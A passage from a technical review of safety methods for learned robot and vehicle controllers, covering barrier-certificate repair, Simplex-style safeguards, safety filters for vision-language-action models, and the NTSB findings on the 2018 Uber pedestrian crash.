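The system starts with a value of zero or less, and the third condition ensures that the value stays zero or less after each step. Unsafe states have positive values, so the system can never reach one.

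For example, suppose a cart on a rail starts at a distance x of between 0.8 and 1 m from the end of the rail, and its controller halves x at every step. Positions where x is 3 m or more are unsafe. The function B(x) = x − 2 is a valid certificate with λ = ½, because it is negative at every starting position, positive at every unsafe position, and its value after a step, x/2 − 2, is always less than half its current value, (x − 2)/2.

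Now an obstacle appears between 1.5 and 1.8 m. The certificate fails because B is negative there. But the cart never enters that region, so the controller is still safe and only the proof needs to change. The function x − 1.2 meets all three conditions.

If the obstacle instead lies between 0.4 and 0.6 m, a cart that starts at 1 m hits it on the way to 0.5 m. No certificate can exist for this controller, so the controller itself has to change.

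### Three stages of repair

Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the original controller and certificate everywhere else. By default, the box extends two obstacle widths beyond the obstacle on each side, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 gets a box from 0 to 5. Inside the box, their program tries three methods in turn and stops when one works:

1. **Refit the certificate's last layer.** The last layer computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers produce. If the features and the policy stay fixed, each condition is a linear inequality in the weights, and a linear program can find weights that satisfy them all. In the cart example, the features are x and a constant, and the refit changes the constant's weight from −2 to −1.2.
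2. **Adjust the policy too.** If no weights work, the linear program reports by how much the best ones still violate the conditions. The program uses this total as a training loss for the local policy, changes the policy slightly, and solves the linear program again.
3. **Retrain inside the box.** If the second stage runs out of time, the program trains a new policy and a new certificate for the box alone.

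The linear program can check only a finite grid of states, so it tightens each condition by a margin that covers the states between grid points. If the value in a condition changes by at most 2 per metre and every state lies within 0.05 m of a grid point, a margin of 0.1 is enough.

Finally, the program calculates where the system could enter or leave the box, and verifies that the third condition also holds for steps that cross from one certificate to the other. If this check succeeds, the proof covers the whole system again. The controller then uses one policy inside the box and the original outside it, and nothing has to check its individual actions during operation.

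### Repair compared with retraining

The team tested four small control problems. Two, B1 and B2, come from lecture notes on nonlinear control. The others are Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Pendulum. They added five randomly placed obstacles to each problem, one after another, which gave 20 cases.

Repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Global retraining, which trained a new policy and certificate for the whole state space, succeeded in three and timed out after 7,200 seconds in the other 17.

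| Benchmark | Global retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, each later obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 to 15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s, then 11 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28 to 29 s |
| Pendulum | Timed out | 932 s | 83 to 86 s |

Repair was 17.3 times faster on average where retraining succeeded, but there were only three such cases, with speedups of 22, 26 and 3.5 times. The timeouts are stronger evidence for repair, since retraining never produced a certified controller for two or more obstacles.

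The later repairs were fast because the program started each one from the policy and certificate produced by the previous repair. The first stage alone was then enough in 15 of the 20 cases. On Mountain Car and Pendulum, the first obstacle needed local retraining, and the first two stages would have failed for every later obstacle as well if the program had started from the original certificate each time.

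The retraining baseline may have been weaker than necessary because Lv and colleagues retrained from scratch. Engineers would probably continue from the existing network's weights, which could be quicker. Lv and colleagues did try faster learning rates, but these never produced a certified controller within the time limit.

After five obstacles were added, the repaired controllers earned 16.2 percent less reward on average than the original policy had. Some loss may be unavoidable, because a controller that has to avoid five obstacles has fewer good routes.

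When the box was 60 percent of its default size, repair failed on all four problems, apparently because the controller had too little room to avoid the obstacle. At 140 percent, Mountain Car and Pendulum needed local retraining again. The team suggests starting with a small box and enlarging it until repair succeeds, but each failed attempt adds to the delay.

### When repair pays for itself

The comparison with shielding covered 200 runs of each problem. The model-predictive shield used a model of the system to check actions during operation, so its total computing time grew with every run, while repair took time only once per obstacle.

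On B1 with three obstacles, repair took 95.7 seconds in total and shielding took 573.2. The shield intervened 1,354 times, about seven times per run. The repaired controller succeeded in every run, with an average reward of 54.6, while the shielded controller succeeded in 97 percent, with an average reward of 51.3. On B2 with three obstacles, the shielded controller succeeded in 99 percent of runs. Those two failures in 200 runs could easily be due to chance, but the six on B1 are less likely to be. Both methods succeeded in every run of the other ten comparisons.

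The choice of 200 runs is arbitrary, so it is more useful to know how many runs it takes before repair uses less total time than shielding. With one obstacle on B1, shielding took 269.8 seconds over 200 runs, or 1.35 seconds per run. Repair took 67.9 seconds and is done only once. If shielding takes the same time on every run, the totals are equal after 67.9/1.35, or about 50 runs. The table gives the same calculation for the other problems.

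| Benchmark | Shielding per run, one obstacle | Repair, one obstacle | Break-even, one obstacle | Break-even, three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1.35 s | 67.9 s | 50 runs | 33 runs |
| B2 | 0.51 s | 50.1 s | 98 runs | 146 runs |
| Mountain Car | 2.94 s | 321.6 s | 109 runs | 75 runs |
| Pendulum | 7.02 s | 932.3 s | 133 runs | 120 runs |

More obstacles usually favour repair, because later repairs take less time while shielding overhead grows. B2 is the exception because its second repair took as long as its first, and three obstacles increased its shielding overhead by only about half.

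On the B1 figures, if a vehicle passed an obstacle 20 times a day, shielding would take two and a half days to use as much computing time as repair. If someone cleared the obstacle after one day, shielding would have used 27 seconds and repair 68. Lv and colleagues therefore claim an advantage for repair only when changes last, and consider shielding well suited to obstacles that soon disappear.

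The break-even point also depends on the kind of shield. A shield that looks up permitted actions in a precomputed table, like the one for the robot under the press, would take much less time per run, but engineers would have to recompute the table once for each new obstacle.

While the program spends five minutes on the first Mountain Car repair, the system also has no proof that it will avoid the obstacle. It has to wait or rely on something else, most obviously a shield. Operators could therefore shield the controller until the repair is ready, and keep the repair only if the obstacle looks permanent.

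### What the repair takes for granted

The repair starts when a perception system reports an obstacle and its exact position. If the reported position is off by half a metre, the program produces a valid proof about the wrong place. The method also assumes an accurate model of the system and exact knowledge of its state. Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the unsafe region when engineers know how large the errors could be, but this also enlarges the box and makes the repair harder.

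The proof for several obstacles requires that the system cannot jump from one box into another in a single step. Obstacles close together therefore have to count as one large obstacle, which again means a larger box. The method does not work for moving obstacles, because the program assumes that the unsafe region is fixed.

The grid is a more basic obstacle to using the method on machines with many state variables, because its size grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the grids used to compute safe sets. Mountain Car and Pendulum have only two state variables each. The experiment therefore supports localized repair for small systems in a fixed environment, but provides little evidence about whether it would work on a walking robot.

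### Neural Simplex: retraining while the backup drives

Shielding and repair can also work together over a longer period. In the original Simplex architecture, once the backup takes over from the advanced controller, it keeps control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrain the network while the backup is in control, then let the network take over again.

When the network proposes an action from which the backup could not recover, the decision module switches control to the backup. The network keeps proposing actions and learning from them, but the machine does not carry them out. Instead, a simulation predicts where each action would have led, and the learning algorithm gives the network a large penalty if the backup could not have recovered from there.

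It does not learn from the backup's actions, because copying a cautious backup could make it cautious too. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a pendulum-balancing policy from the start. Policies that learned from the backup's replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while policies penalized for their own unsafe proposals never did. Learning from corrected actions had also worked badly with PPO in the spacecraft study by Hamilton and colleagues. In the pendulum test it failed even with DDPG, which can learn from actions its policy did not choose. The two training methods differed both in which actions they learned from and in whether they used penalties, so the test does not show how much each difference contributed.

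To avoid frequent switching, the decision module uses a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. The team's main example was a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that decelerate it at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 m and 1 cm for sensor blind spots gives a threshold of 0.41 m. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within that distance. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which gives it at least four control steps before the backup might have to take over again.

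The rover drove to a target among 12 obstacles from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and drove for about 71,000 steps in total, with one training update per step. The team then tested the network without its backup on 1,000 new runs.

| Network | Reached the target | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 865 | 100 | 35 |
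| After 20,000 updates | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| After 50,000 updates | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| After 71,000 updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |

These 71,000 retraining updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on the places where the network had gone wrong.

The second main example was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. A controller cannot remove insulin once it has given too much, so the backup turns off the pump. After only 61 updates, the share of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 percent to zero. But the team had deliberately undertrained the network, so this gain is weak evidence of what retraining would do for a well-trained one.

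Neural Simplex does not produce a proof for the retrained network. The rover's network still failed in 8 of 1,000 runs without the backup, so the backup and decision module have to stay. The 12 obstacles never moved, so the team did not measure how the rover adapted to new ones. In principle, the backup would protect the rover from a new obstacle immediately, as long as the sensors detected it, and the network would gradually learn to avoid it. Localized repair does not provide this immediate protection, but it produces a proof and does not require a monitor afterward.

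### Improving the safeguard instead of the network

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and reduce how often the safeguard interrupts it. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe that proofs about a backup controller are usually too cautious, so the decision module overrides the advanced controller in many states where the backup could still have recovered.

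Their program extends the proof during operation. In their introductory example, a quantity has to stay between −3 and 8, and the advanced controller tries to keep it high. The initial proof covers values from −1 to 2. When the controller tries to move to 4, the program confirms that the backup could recover from there and adds the new states to the proved region. At 6, the existing backup would let the value rise past 8. The program then searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that returns the system to the proved region. Two "down" commands are enough, so it adds them to the backup and extends the region to 6.

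Maderbacher and colleagues tested this with a simulated racing car on simplified versions of two Formula 1 tracks. The program needed many new proofs on the first lap and far fewer later, levelling off at about 40 per lap. An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds and a new proof less than a second, which is still a long time for a racing car. They suggest that if the onboard computer is too slow, the backup can drive while the program completes the proof separately.

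Patching the backup took much longer. Ten laps took 4 hours of computing on one track and 18 on the other, so the team recommends patching it in a simulator before deployment.

Trying to prove larger regions at once requires fewer proofs, but more of them fail. Over 7.5 laps with one setting, the system extended the region 2,945 times and used the backup 123 times. When it tried regions four times as wide in each direction, it needed only 803 extensions but used the backup 268 times.

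This approach makes an add-on less intrusive without changing the learned controller. But a new obstacle calls for a more intrusive add-on, because states that used to be recoverable may no longer be. Before the controller can use those states again, engineers have to recheck any proof that assumed they were recoverable.

### Training the network with its constraint

Zhao and colleagues' safe-by-design networks need no separate filter, because their final layer replaces forbidden commands. It calculates candidate commands on the edges of the permitted range and picks the permitted candidate closest to the network's proposal.

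The system stays inside the safe set even when the network learns the term that γ otherwise fixes, because the learned term must be zero at the set's border. This keeps h from falling there, whatever the network learns elsewhere.

In simulations of a point moving among three obstacles, the cost measured how far the commands departed from those of a simple controller that heads straight for the goal. The jointly trained network had an average cost of 226. Filters added to the simple controller had costs of 379 with a well-chosen constant, 1,095 with a poor one, and 574 with a poor one that the filter could adjust during operation. Joint training reduced the cost by about 40 percent compared with the best fixed filter, although its results varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 95.

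These figures do not isolate the benefit of training the network and constraint together, because the filters were applied to a hand-written controller, not a trained network. The direct comparison is only an illustration, in which a network trained with penalties and given a filter afterwards headed into a gap between obstacles and got stuck because the filter intervened too late. The jointly trained network went around the gap. Zhao and colleagues report that filtered networks got stuck more often, but give no rates.

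The jointly trained network was modestly faster than the filters, taking 11.3 seconds to run the test set compared with 13.3 to 14.5 seconds. An ordinary network took 0.4 seconds but broke the constraints in 2.7 percent of cases. Enforcing the constraints therefore takes most of the computing time in both the jointly trained network and the filters.

Zhao and colleagues did not test an obstacle that appears after training. The final layer could in principle enforce a constraint for the new obstacle if engineers supplied a valid barrier function. But the rest of the network would not have been trained with that constraint, so the robot might get stuck in the same way as the one whose filter was added after training.

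## Robots run by large learned models: a safety layer or safety training

Verifiers can prove small controllers safe or repair them, but many robot arms and household robots now run on much larger networks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", into motion commands. It usually starts as a large model trained on images and text from the internet. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. Some VLAs generate chunks in a similar way.

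Both learn mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce their movements. In use, the robot typically carries out the first few actions of a chunk, then takes new images and generates another.

Nobody can yet prove that a large learned model running a robot is safe as a whole. Like TaxiNet, the model reads camera images, and there is no formula for which images show a dangerous situation, so a verifier would have no complete property to check. Engineers can train the model to act more safely, or leave it unchanged and put a safety layer between it and the motors.

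### SafeVLA: a budget for unsafe behaviour

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, chose training. They gave the model a reward for completing its task and a separate cost for each kind of unsafe behaviour, then looked for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ bᵢ for every hazard i.

Here cᵢ is 1 when action aₜ in state sₜ breaks safety rule i and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the budget for violations of that rule. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later violations less weight. E is the average over many runs.

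The training algorithm multiplies each cost by a weight λᵢ and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the average cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. Engineers therefore choose how much unsafe behaviour to tolerate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty accordingly.

The team trained and tested the model in simulated homes, using 150,000 indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. The scenes contained hazards such as tight corners, fragile items close together, a knife balanced on an edge and a lit stove. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success. The cost in the table is roughly the number of violations per run.

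| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Overall, the safety cost fell by 83.58 percent. Zhang and colleagues report a relative gain of 3.85 percent in task success, with the average success rate rising from about 78 to 81 percent.

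This is a large improvement, and it covers hazards that would be hard to specify in a conventional filter. But the robot still caused about eight violations per run on the hardest task. The constraint also limits only the average number of violations per run. A budget of 1 allows a policy that brushes against a chair once in every run, and also one that causes no violations in 99 runs and 100 in the next.

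### Penalising only the dangerous moments

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) criticises this kind of training for another reason. The penalty influences every update, including those for moments when the robot is in no danger, which can make the policy too cautious.

A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot will have after an action if it behaves as safely as possible from then on. If the estimate for the policy's action is well above zero, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training drops the task reward and moves the policy towards actions with a higher estimated margin.

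The critic needs a safety score for every camera image, which would take people a long time to provide. A vision-language model scores the images instead, by answering questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. The team then calibrates the scores using one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

Across five navigation and manipulation environments, ShieldVLA had an average safety cost 57 percent lower than SafeVLA's and a success rate 13 points higher. Despite its name, ShieldVLA does not use a shield during operation. Tayal and Nambi report test results but do not guarantee safety, because the critic's estimates may be wrong.

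*SafeDojo* (2026) also trains a VLA against safety costs, but gets them from a model that predicts future video. If the predictions are accurate, the policy can learn from predicted accidents instead of real ones.

### AEGIS: a barrier around the gripper

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, argue that retraining a VLA costs too much and still leaves safety dependent on how well the model generalises. Their safety layer, AEGIS, works with an existing VLA without retraining it:

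1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, examines the image and picks out the one object most likely to get in the robot's way.
2. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth measurements give a cloud of points on its surface. The program discards the farthest 20 percent of the points as likely errors.
3. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's gripper.
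4. A control barrier function h measures the gap between the ellipsoids. The filter applies the same condition as for the braking car, with γ = 10 per second, and selects the permitted command closest to the VLA's.

With this setting, the gripper may approach the obstacle at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm away and up to 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm away. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2 percent of the control cycle.

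Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5, a widely used VLA, in 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects near the target or in the robot's path. The four groups of tasks vary the layout, goal, objects and task length.

| Task group | Collision-free runs, VLA alone | Collision-free runs, with AEGIS | Task success, VLA alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
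| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Objects | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

An earlier abstract of *VLSA* gives larger average gains of 59 and 17 points. These figures match the results of a simpler test in which the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it.

The filter raised task success in three groups because collisions had been causing failures. Without it, the robot often knocked over an obstacle, which could then hide the target. A run could still count as a success after a collision, so the success rates do not measure how often the robot completed its task safely.

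With AEGIS, the robot still collided in 31 percent of runs, although Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the program has identified the right object and that each ellipsoid completely encloses what it represents. Step 2 can break the second assumption by discarding points that belong to the object, such as the neck of a bottle. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something. The filter's mathematics is sound, but most of the remaining risk comes from the perception that supplies its inputs.

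These figures do not show whether AEGIS is better or worse than SafeVLA, because SafeVLA's cost metric counts several kinds of violation by a robot moving through a home, while AEGIS was tested on collisions at a table.

### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

Success on the long tasks fell by eight points with AEGIS. Hu and colleagues observed that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then failed to finish its task. The filter had pushed the gripper into positions rare in the training data, such as high above the table, and the VLA behaved erratically from there.

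Policies trained by imitation are especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose every demonstrator moved a cup along roughly the same path, and a filter pushes the gripper 15 cm to one side. No demonstration shows how to continue from that position, so the policy may output a poor action that takes the robot even further from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can train a policy with its filter in place, but the large collections of human demonstrations contain no filter interventions.

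Hu and colleagues suggest collecting training data from the states the filter pushes the robot into. This would adapt the core controller to the filter, and engineers might have to repeat the process when they changed the filter.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that intervenes earlier, while the VLA is still generating its chunk of actions. The method can therefore account for collisions later in the planned movement, whereas a filter that checks only the next action cannot respond until the robot is close to the obstacle.

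### Slowing down on the intended path

A filter can also avoid unfamiliar positions by changing only the robot's speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, call their version path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS. It converts each chunk into a smooth path and then repeats a check up to 1,000 times a second:

1. The program plans a short movement along the path, followed by braking to a stop on the same path.
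2. It calculates everywhere a nearby person or object could be during that time, given limits on speed, acceleration and measurement error.
3. If the plan meets the safety rule for all of those positions, the robot carries out the next part of the movement. If not, it follows the last braking plan that passed.

For example, if a hand can move at 2 m/s and the robot needs a tenth of a second to stop, the program must allow for the hand being 20 cm closer when the robot stops. The safety argument is the same as for Black-Box Simplex, since the robot always has a checked plan in reserve.

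The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speed, so slowing the robot does not by itself create an unfamiliar input, and the policy can continue normally when the person moves away.

PACS can enforce two safety rules. The stricter one requires the robot to be still whenever contact is possible. The other permits contact below an energy limit, which depends on the part of the body. In the tests, the limit was 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving part of the robot behaves like a 3 kg mass, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42 cm/s and 2.6 cm/s.

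The next table shows success rates over 100 simulated runs per task, with an object moving across the tabletop. Both filters had to follow the stricter rule.

| Task | Ordinary controller, no filter | PACS controller, braking off | PACS | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100% | 92% | 97% | 11% |
| Move a can | 99% | 83% | 80% | 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 74% | 34% | 30% | 0% |
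| Average | 91% | 70% | 69% | 4% |

Römer and colleagues claim an advantage of up to 68 percent over barrier filters. That figure is in percentage points and compares the barrier filter with PACS under the rule that permits gentle contact. When both methods are under the same rule, the gap is 65 points.

PACS needs the policy's commands converted into joint movements, and this conversion reduced the average success rate by 21 percentage points. Braking reduced it by only one more. Römer and colleagues attribute the larger loss to small inaccuracies, which matter most when fitting the nut. An engineer who added PACS to the ordinary controller would have to accept both losses or improve the conversion.

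A diffusion policy on a real robot arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person reached in to take green ones. It succeeded in 80 percent of 30 runs with PACS and 43 percent with the barrier filter. Without any filter, it succeeded in 77 percent but broke the safety rule in every run. PACS had no violations in this task or in two others, taking blocks from a moving hand and putting a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face, and the team then demonstrated the task with a real person.

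These results seem to conflict with those for AEGIS, where a barrier filter raised task success, probably because the obstacles differ. Waiting on the path works well when the obstacle is a person's hand, which soon moves away, but a robot whose filter can only brake will wait forever for a milk carton to move. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work and suggest planning a new path around them. A robot that works around both people and clutter would need to be able to wait and to plan new paths, and the policy would again have to be able to follow each new path.

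### Hazards without a shape

Both filters represent danger as a region of space that the robot must avoid or enter slowly. This does not work for every household hazard. Tilting a full cup causes a spill even if the gripper stays far from every obstacle. A robot asked to cut bread has to hold a knife, so a rule to keep away from knives would prevent the task. A rule about the gripper's position would let the robot wave the blade near someone's face.

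Engineers can express some of these hazards as geometric constraints. For example, they could limit how far a full cup may tilt, or extend the gripper's ellipsoid to include the blade. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites a barrier filter that enforces constraints based on the meaning of a scene without changing the policy. But someone has to anticipate each hazard, and the robot has to detect when a constraint applies, because a tilt limit won't prevent a spill if the robot misclassifies a full cup as empty.

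SafeVLA uses a simulator that can detect unsafe events, such as a knife falling. The policy learns to avoid these events from that signal alone, so no one has to specify geometrically which movements cause them. Researchers have tried to make filters equally flexible by having them learn to recognize danger.

### Filters that work on a learned summary of the image

A latent-space filter replaces positions and distances with a latent state, a list of numbers that a network produces to summarise the camera images. A world model predicts how this state will change after each action. A classifier marks some latent states as failures, and another network learns a safety value, which is meant to be positive when the robot can still avoid failure. If the proposed action has a low value, the filter switches to a learned backup policy.

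In principle, this can cover a spill if people can label images that show one. But the filter is learned, as with FAITH and S2C, so the barrier filter's proof no longer applies.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, try to recover part of the guarantee. Their filter compares each predicted safety value with the value it calculates after the next image arrives. If the predictions are often too optimistic, it demands a higher value before allowing an action. It does this by adjusting a tolerance αₜ after every step:

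αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current allowance and 0 otherwise. The lower the tolerance, the more cautious the filter. With a target α of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers the tolerance by 0.04 and each acceptable prediction raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one prediction in five is an error, so the long-run error rate settles at or below the target.

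The team tested this on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is negative.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
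| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps by 61 to 86 percent compared with the fixed threshold and used the backup about as often. However, with any of the filters, the car reached less than a quarter as many goals, so it was safer largely because it spent much of its time not doing its task.

The guarantee also covers only the long-run rate of errors in the learned safety value. It permits errors at any particular moment and does not cover physical harm. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. If the safety value stays high as a cup begins to spill, the filter records no error and does not become more cautious. They also trained the safety value using the true distance to the nearest obstacle, so their experiment tests ordinary collision avoidance and does not show how well such a filter would handle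 a spill.

*Towards Safe World Models* explains that the latent state can contain everything needed to predict the reward but omit information needed for safety. If a robot is rewarded for moving mugs, its world model may represent full and empty mugs identically, and then no threshold can make the filter treat them differently. The survey adds that planners tend to pick actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the actions the robot takes.

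### A learned ranking inside fixed limits

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a world model but don't rely on it for any guarantee. A VLA and other planners propose up to 16 short sequences of actions. The world model predicts how much progress each would make and how likely it is to cause a collision or leave the robot stuck. A shield with no learned parts then removes every sequence that breaks a fixed limit, for example on joint movement, stability or stopping distance. The robot starts the best-ranked sequence that remains. If none remains, it stops, backs up, looks for new options or asks a person for help, in that order.

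The team also trained the world model to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70 percent of the actions given a 70 percent chance of collision should lead to one. Without this calibration, the model ranked actions almost as well, but the average error in its probabilities rose from 4 to 14 percentage points, which would make any fixed risk threshold unreliable.

Each row in the next table covers 600 simulated runs of long manipulation tasks.

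| Method | Task success | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, unchecked | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |

The shield prevented most of the collisions but left the robot stuck more often, and the ranking more than offset this. Combining the two raised task success by seven points over the shield alone, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. The three-point gain over ranking alone could be due to chance, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, although adding the shield to ranking clearly reduced collisions.

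The timing supports the same division of work. On the robot's own computer, the shield took 14 milliseconds and a full decision using the world model took 590 milliseconds. The robot can therefore run the shield in every control cycle and use the latest ranking when it is ready. If the world model is slow or fails, the robot performs its task less well, but the fixed limits still apply.

The guarantee rules out only actions that would break those limits according to the robot's own information. Zhong and colleagues list hazards it does not cover, including a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. With the same shield, the collision rate ranged from 3 percent with the learned ranking to 7 percent with random choices, so safety still depended partly on the quality of the actions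 that reached the shield. All three authors work for a robotics company, and they have not yet tested the complete system on a real robot.

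## Automated cars: emergency braking, fallback manoeuvres and parallel driving systems

Automated cars have carried safeguards on public roads for years, and two accidents are unusually well documented. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Car developers still disagree about how much safety should depend on a second system rather than on the learned driver itself.

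### How Uber's car misread a pedestrian

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) at night, with one employee behind the wheel, when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away. Even at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car needed only about 28 m to stop. But the software kept changing how it classified her, as the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows.

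| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
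| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the woman would have moved about 4 m sideways in the three seconds before the software first classified her as a bicycle. A continuous track would have shown her crossing the road.

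The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed that she meant to cross, because Uber's design assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had classified her consistently.

### One second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back its braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

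After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the permitted rate of 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its braking limit of 7 m/s². The table gives a simplified calculation of what earlier braking could have achieved. The calculation starts 1.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 22 m away at 43 mph, and leaves out the fact that the car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn.

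| Response | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking, build-up limited to 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Immediate braking, build-up limited to 20 m/s³, as Uber later allowed | About 23 mph |

Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have made little difference at that stage. A faster build-up would have helped much more, and an earlier correct prediction would have helped most.

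These restrictions left the operator as the only safeguard against a late emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding. They named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

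Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and people become worse at monitoring an automated system when it rarely fails. Improving the automation can therefore make the human monitor less attentive, so the monitor is not independent of the system.

### The braking system that Uber turned off

The Volvo had its own forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two companies' systems.

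Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Volvo's emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at almost 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid a collision with a pedestrian or reduce its severity. However, Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy and a car of the same model. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The exact number of avoided collisions is uncertain, but the braking would very probably have helped.

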